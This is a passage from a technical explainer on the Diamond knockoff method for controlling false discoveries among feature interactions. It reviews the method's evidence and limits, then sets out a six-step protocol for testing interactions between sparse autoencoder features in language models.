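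Diamond estimates the number of false pairs among the original pairs above a threshold as $K-2KK$, where $K$ is the number of pairs above the threshold with at least one knockoff and $KK$ is the number with two. A pair of irrelevant variables has four equally likely versions, three of which include a knockoff. The $KK$ pairs with two knockoffs therefore imply about $KK$ false original pairs and $3KK$ pairs with at least one knockoff. Each of the remaining $K-3KK$ pairs combines a relevant variable with a knockoff and implies one more false original pair. With 100 original pairs above the threshold, $K=30$ and $KK=8$, the estimate is 14 false pairs, or 14 percent.

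This count omits pairs of relevant variables that do not interact with each other. Such pairs are a serious problem because common interaction scores are high whenever both variables matter separately. Chen and colleagues therefore use flexible curves to predict each pair's score from the two variables' separate scores, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

The simulations used ten artificial functions, each with 30 variables, only ten of which affected the outcome. The target false discovery rate was 20 percent. With the correction step, Diamond stayed within that target for every type of model tested, but it did not without the step or with standard tests based on shuffled data.

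The simulations seem to have used independent variables, which makes the problem easier and weakens one of the robustness tests. In that test, Chen and colleagues made deliberately bad knockoffs by shuffling each column separately, and Diamond still controlled the error rate. But shuffled columns are nearly valid knockoffs when the variables are independent.

Diamond's best real-data evidence comes from a fruit-fly embryo dataset with 36 variables and a list of known interactions. Three to five of the top five pairs were on the list, depending on the model, except for one type of model that hardly distinguished between pairs. On data from 442 diabetes patients, three types of model selected the pair of body mass index and triglycerides. The studies cited in support mostly link these two measures to diabetes, which is weaker evidence that they interact.

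Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Diamond tends to be too conservative, handles only pairs, and cannot distinguish direct interactions from those that arise through a third variable. It would not have solved the "Starbucks" problem either, because a pair that stands in for a missing feature improves the prediction and would count as a true discovery.

The nearest precedent for dictionaries, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), tests single features rather than pairs. It used knockoffs on 512 features of a small model and selected 129 as relevant to sentiment, with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. The knockoffs assumed normally distributed feature strengths, but SAE strengths are mostly zero, so the true rate could differ from the target. The 512 features were the most active of 32,768, which excludes rare ones. Applying Diamond to all 16,384 features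 of a typical dictionary would mean scoring about 537 million pairs, counting pairs that include knockoffs.

### A protocol for testing interactions

The following order uses recorded text to narrow down the candidates and interventions to test those that remain.

1. Fit flexible main effects. Give each feature its own curve, and let the model include interactions only afterwards. The first model also provides a baseline for how much interactions add. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* compared decision trees that could not represent interactions with trees that could, and the AUC for predicting high blood pressure rose only from 0.8740 to 0.8769.

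2. Choose the scale before looking at any pair. Logits are a reasonable default for predictions of the next word. If the question concerns probabilities, report both.

3. Hold out data. Rank the pairs on one part of the text and estimate the strongest ones on another, as *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* does for combinations of chemicals. Otherwise, the selected estimates will be too large. Whole documents should go into one part or the other, because neighboring tokens are too similar to count as new data.

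4. Compare each pair with matched controls. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features reduced a model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent. Control pairs should also have similar main effects and co-activate about as often, since both affect the estimated interaction.

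5. Correct for every pair in the search, not only those on the final list. *Complex genetic effects linked to plasma protein abundance in the UK Biobank* divided the usual 5 percent threshold by its 1,389,888 tests, which gives $3.6\times10^{-8}$. For the 134 million pairs of a dictionary, the threshold would be $3.7\times10^{-10}$. A researcher who can accept some false findings could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the p-values and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$, with $m$ tests and a target rate of $q$. If 1,000 pairs pass at a target of 10 percent, the threshold is $7.5\times10^{-7}$.

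6. Intervene on new tokens where both features are active. Testing 1,000 pairs on 100 tokens each takes 300,000 edited runs, plus the unedited ones. Report the four average outcomes and the spread of the contrast. Repeat the test with smaller edits and with later neurons restricted to their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a further control: edits at a neighboring token changed the activations about as much but did not restore the model's stated confidence, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. If a pair passes the first five steps but shows no contrast here, a third feature or the topic of the text probably explains the association.
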